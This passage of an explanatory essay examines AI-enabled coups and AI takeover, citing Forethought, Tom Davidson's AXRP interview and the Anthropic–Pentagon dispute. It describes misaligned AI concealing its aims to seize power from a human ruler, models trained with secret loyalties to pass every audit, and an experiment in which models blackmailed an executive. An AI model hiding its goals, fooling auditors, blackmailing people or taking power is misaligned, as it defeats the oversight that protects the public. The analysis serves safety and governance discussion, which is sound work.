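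On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

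A supplier that refuses has some power while its customer depends on it. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report from March that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. But the department had already ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. OpenAI's agreement shows how quickly a government can turn to another supplier, just as China's leaders replaced General Xu when he refused to march on Beijing. The agreement doesn't show that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had refused.

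### A plotter who loses control

A leader who replaces his army with AI may be wrong to think it is loyal to him. A misaligned AI that hides its misalignment well has good reason to help him, because he is giving it weapons and removing the people who might have stopped it. Forethought expects that a coup relying on such an AI might well succeed for a time, until the AI took power from the leader. His rule could therefore be the first stage of an AI takeover.

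Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, hoped that plotters would be afraid to rely on an AI with secret loyalties. A company head who found that his AI could hide its loyalty to him would have to wonder whether it was also hiding goals of its own. Even if he thought the chance was only one in twenty, he would be risking the comfortable life he already has.

Davidson told AXRP that he wasn't convinced, because a company willing to release a model has already accepted some risk that it is misaligned, and training it to be loyal to one person need not add much to that risk. Filan answered that a plotter would also have to spread the model through the army faster than a cautious company would. Davidson agreed that this gave some hope, provided that companies take misalignment seriously.

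The same doubt could restrain a president. If everyone knows that nobody can make AI reliably obedient, a sensible president won't entrust an army to it. Making AI reliably obedient would remove this reason for caution.

### Which would be likelier, and which worse

Davidson ranks AI takeover as the most important danger from AI and AI-enabled coups as perhaps the second. He thinks extra effort on coups would do more good, though, because so few people work on them. He gives no probability for either.

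An operator's coup requires fewer new assumptions about motives, since many people throughout history have wanted more power. A takeover by AI requires a misaligned system whose aims its developers failed to detect. Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become feasible first, because a company could use a million AI systems to teach a model to pass every test, whereas a misaligned model would have to work out how to pass them on its own. The danger from operators therefore probably comes earlier. A misaligned AI might still be more likely to end up ruling, because it could take power from a human who had seized it.

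Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that a human ruler might be worse than an AI one. He says that people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that current AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He expects future systems to live up to human morality better, on average, than a randomly chosen person. He calls the essay a rough note, and adds in Forethought's newsletter version that future systems may be less nice than current ones, because developers will train them more to complete profitable tasks and less to be harmless and honest.

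An AI system's politeness in conversation is weak evidence of how it would rule. In Anthropic's experiment, models that were polite to users also blackmailed an executive, and a misaligned system waiting for a chance to take power would be polite too.

One statistical objection in the LessWrong discussion of the essay is that we know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value, so the worst AI could be far worse than the worst human. Suppose the possible human rulers would score 40, 50 or 60 out of 100 for how well they would treat everyone else, and the possible AI rulers would score 0, 80 or 100. The AIs average 60 and the humans 50, but if only the worst of each would seize power, the choice is between a human who scores 40 and an AI that scores 0.

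The same reasoning counts against human plotters, because people who would overthrow a government are not a random sample. But it counts more heavily against AI, where the range is wider. One LessWrong commenter recalled that several people on the forum had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The commenter also pointed out that readers were treating Davidson's "might be worse" as "will be worse on average".

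A human ruler would presumably want some other people to survive, whereas a misaligned AI might not care whether anyone did. That makes AI takeover the worse danger where human extinction is concerned. For most other outcomes, nobody knows enough about the values of future AI systems to say whether an AI or a human ruler would be worse.

Either kind of rule could last a very long time. Human dictators have depended on allies who could betray them, and they eventually die. Forethought suggests that a ruler could replace even his closest supporters with loyal AI, then leave the systems to pursue his goals after his death. But the systems would have to keep pursuing those goals for decades or centuries, with nobody able to correct them if they drifted. The longer a human dictatorship relied on them, the more its survival would depend on solving the alignment problem.

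### Putting the helpers back

Some of Forethought's proposed safeguards are meant to make a ruler need people again. An army could put human officers in charge of small groups of robots, so that a general could command a large force only through those officers. Or it could require several officials to approve an order, and let a court block it. It could also use only human soldiers to deal with unrest at home, and give every robot an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

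Under such rules, a plotter who needed ten officers would again have ten people who might refuse or reveal the plot. He could still try to convince each of them that the others had already agreed. The rules would also slow an army in a war, which gives commanders a legitimate reason to drop them.

Competition between AI developers is another check, because a plotter can't rely on his own AI if half the army uses somebody else's. The check fails if military suppliers all use the same company's AI to design their systems, since a secret loyalty built into that AI could then spread to every weapon. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, especially if AI starts to speed up its own development or a government merges the companies into a single project.

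An auditor can test a model's behaviour for signs of a secret loyalty, but a company that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. Davidson wants companies to keep the people who train a model from seeing the tests that others will run on it. Forethought also wants auditors to have the training data, the code and the code's change history, because planting a loyalty may take unusual methods that leave traces there. The company can record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the model. This would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty already present when the company took the fingerprint.

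Auditors would have the most trouble with a company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's. The auditors' own AI tools would be weaker than the model they were checking. If they borrowed better tools from the company, those might have the same secret loyalty.

Sharing the most capable models would narrow that gap, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Forethought therefore proposes different rules for different abilities. It says the public should normally have access to AI that is good at strategy, while companies should give hacking ability first to those who defend important systems. It also says the ability to design weapons should not be public and that several government bodies should oversee it.

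A plotter might remove all these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came along, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. It also says that a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Anthropic dispute has weakened that second reply, because the department punished the company for keeping its terms, even though it didn't change them. So far, an appeals court has let part of the punishment stand.

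### Who decides what a model refuses

The most direct safeguard is to train AI systems to obey the law, to refuse to help with a coup and to refuse to plant secret loyalties in other systems. Forethought wants AI companies to do this. If all copies of a model reliably refused, a plotter would lose the whole workforce at once, whereas a human mutiny might leave some helpers in place.

The appeals court's concern about refusals in the field applies to AI models too. A model that can refuse an illegal order can also refuse a legal one by mistake, and whoever trained it has some say over what an elected government can do. Superiors can replace a single soldier who refuses, but if a model refuses, so does every copy of it, following rules that a private company may have written years earlier.

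When the courts and the president disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, somebody has to decide what the rules mean. Forethought considers three possibilities and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows the intent of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain power that nobody else can see. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, a plotter could find a loophole. Forethought's most confident advice is to test models beforehand on as many strange cases as possible.

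A government that buys AI models from several suppliers gives each company less power to block a lawful operation. But it then needs only one supplier whose model will carry out an unlawful one. A law requiring every supplier's models to refuse the same orders would prevent this, if legislators passed it before a leader who wanted to give such orders controlled the legislature.
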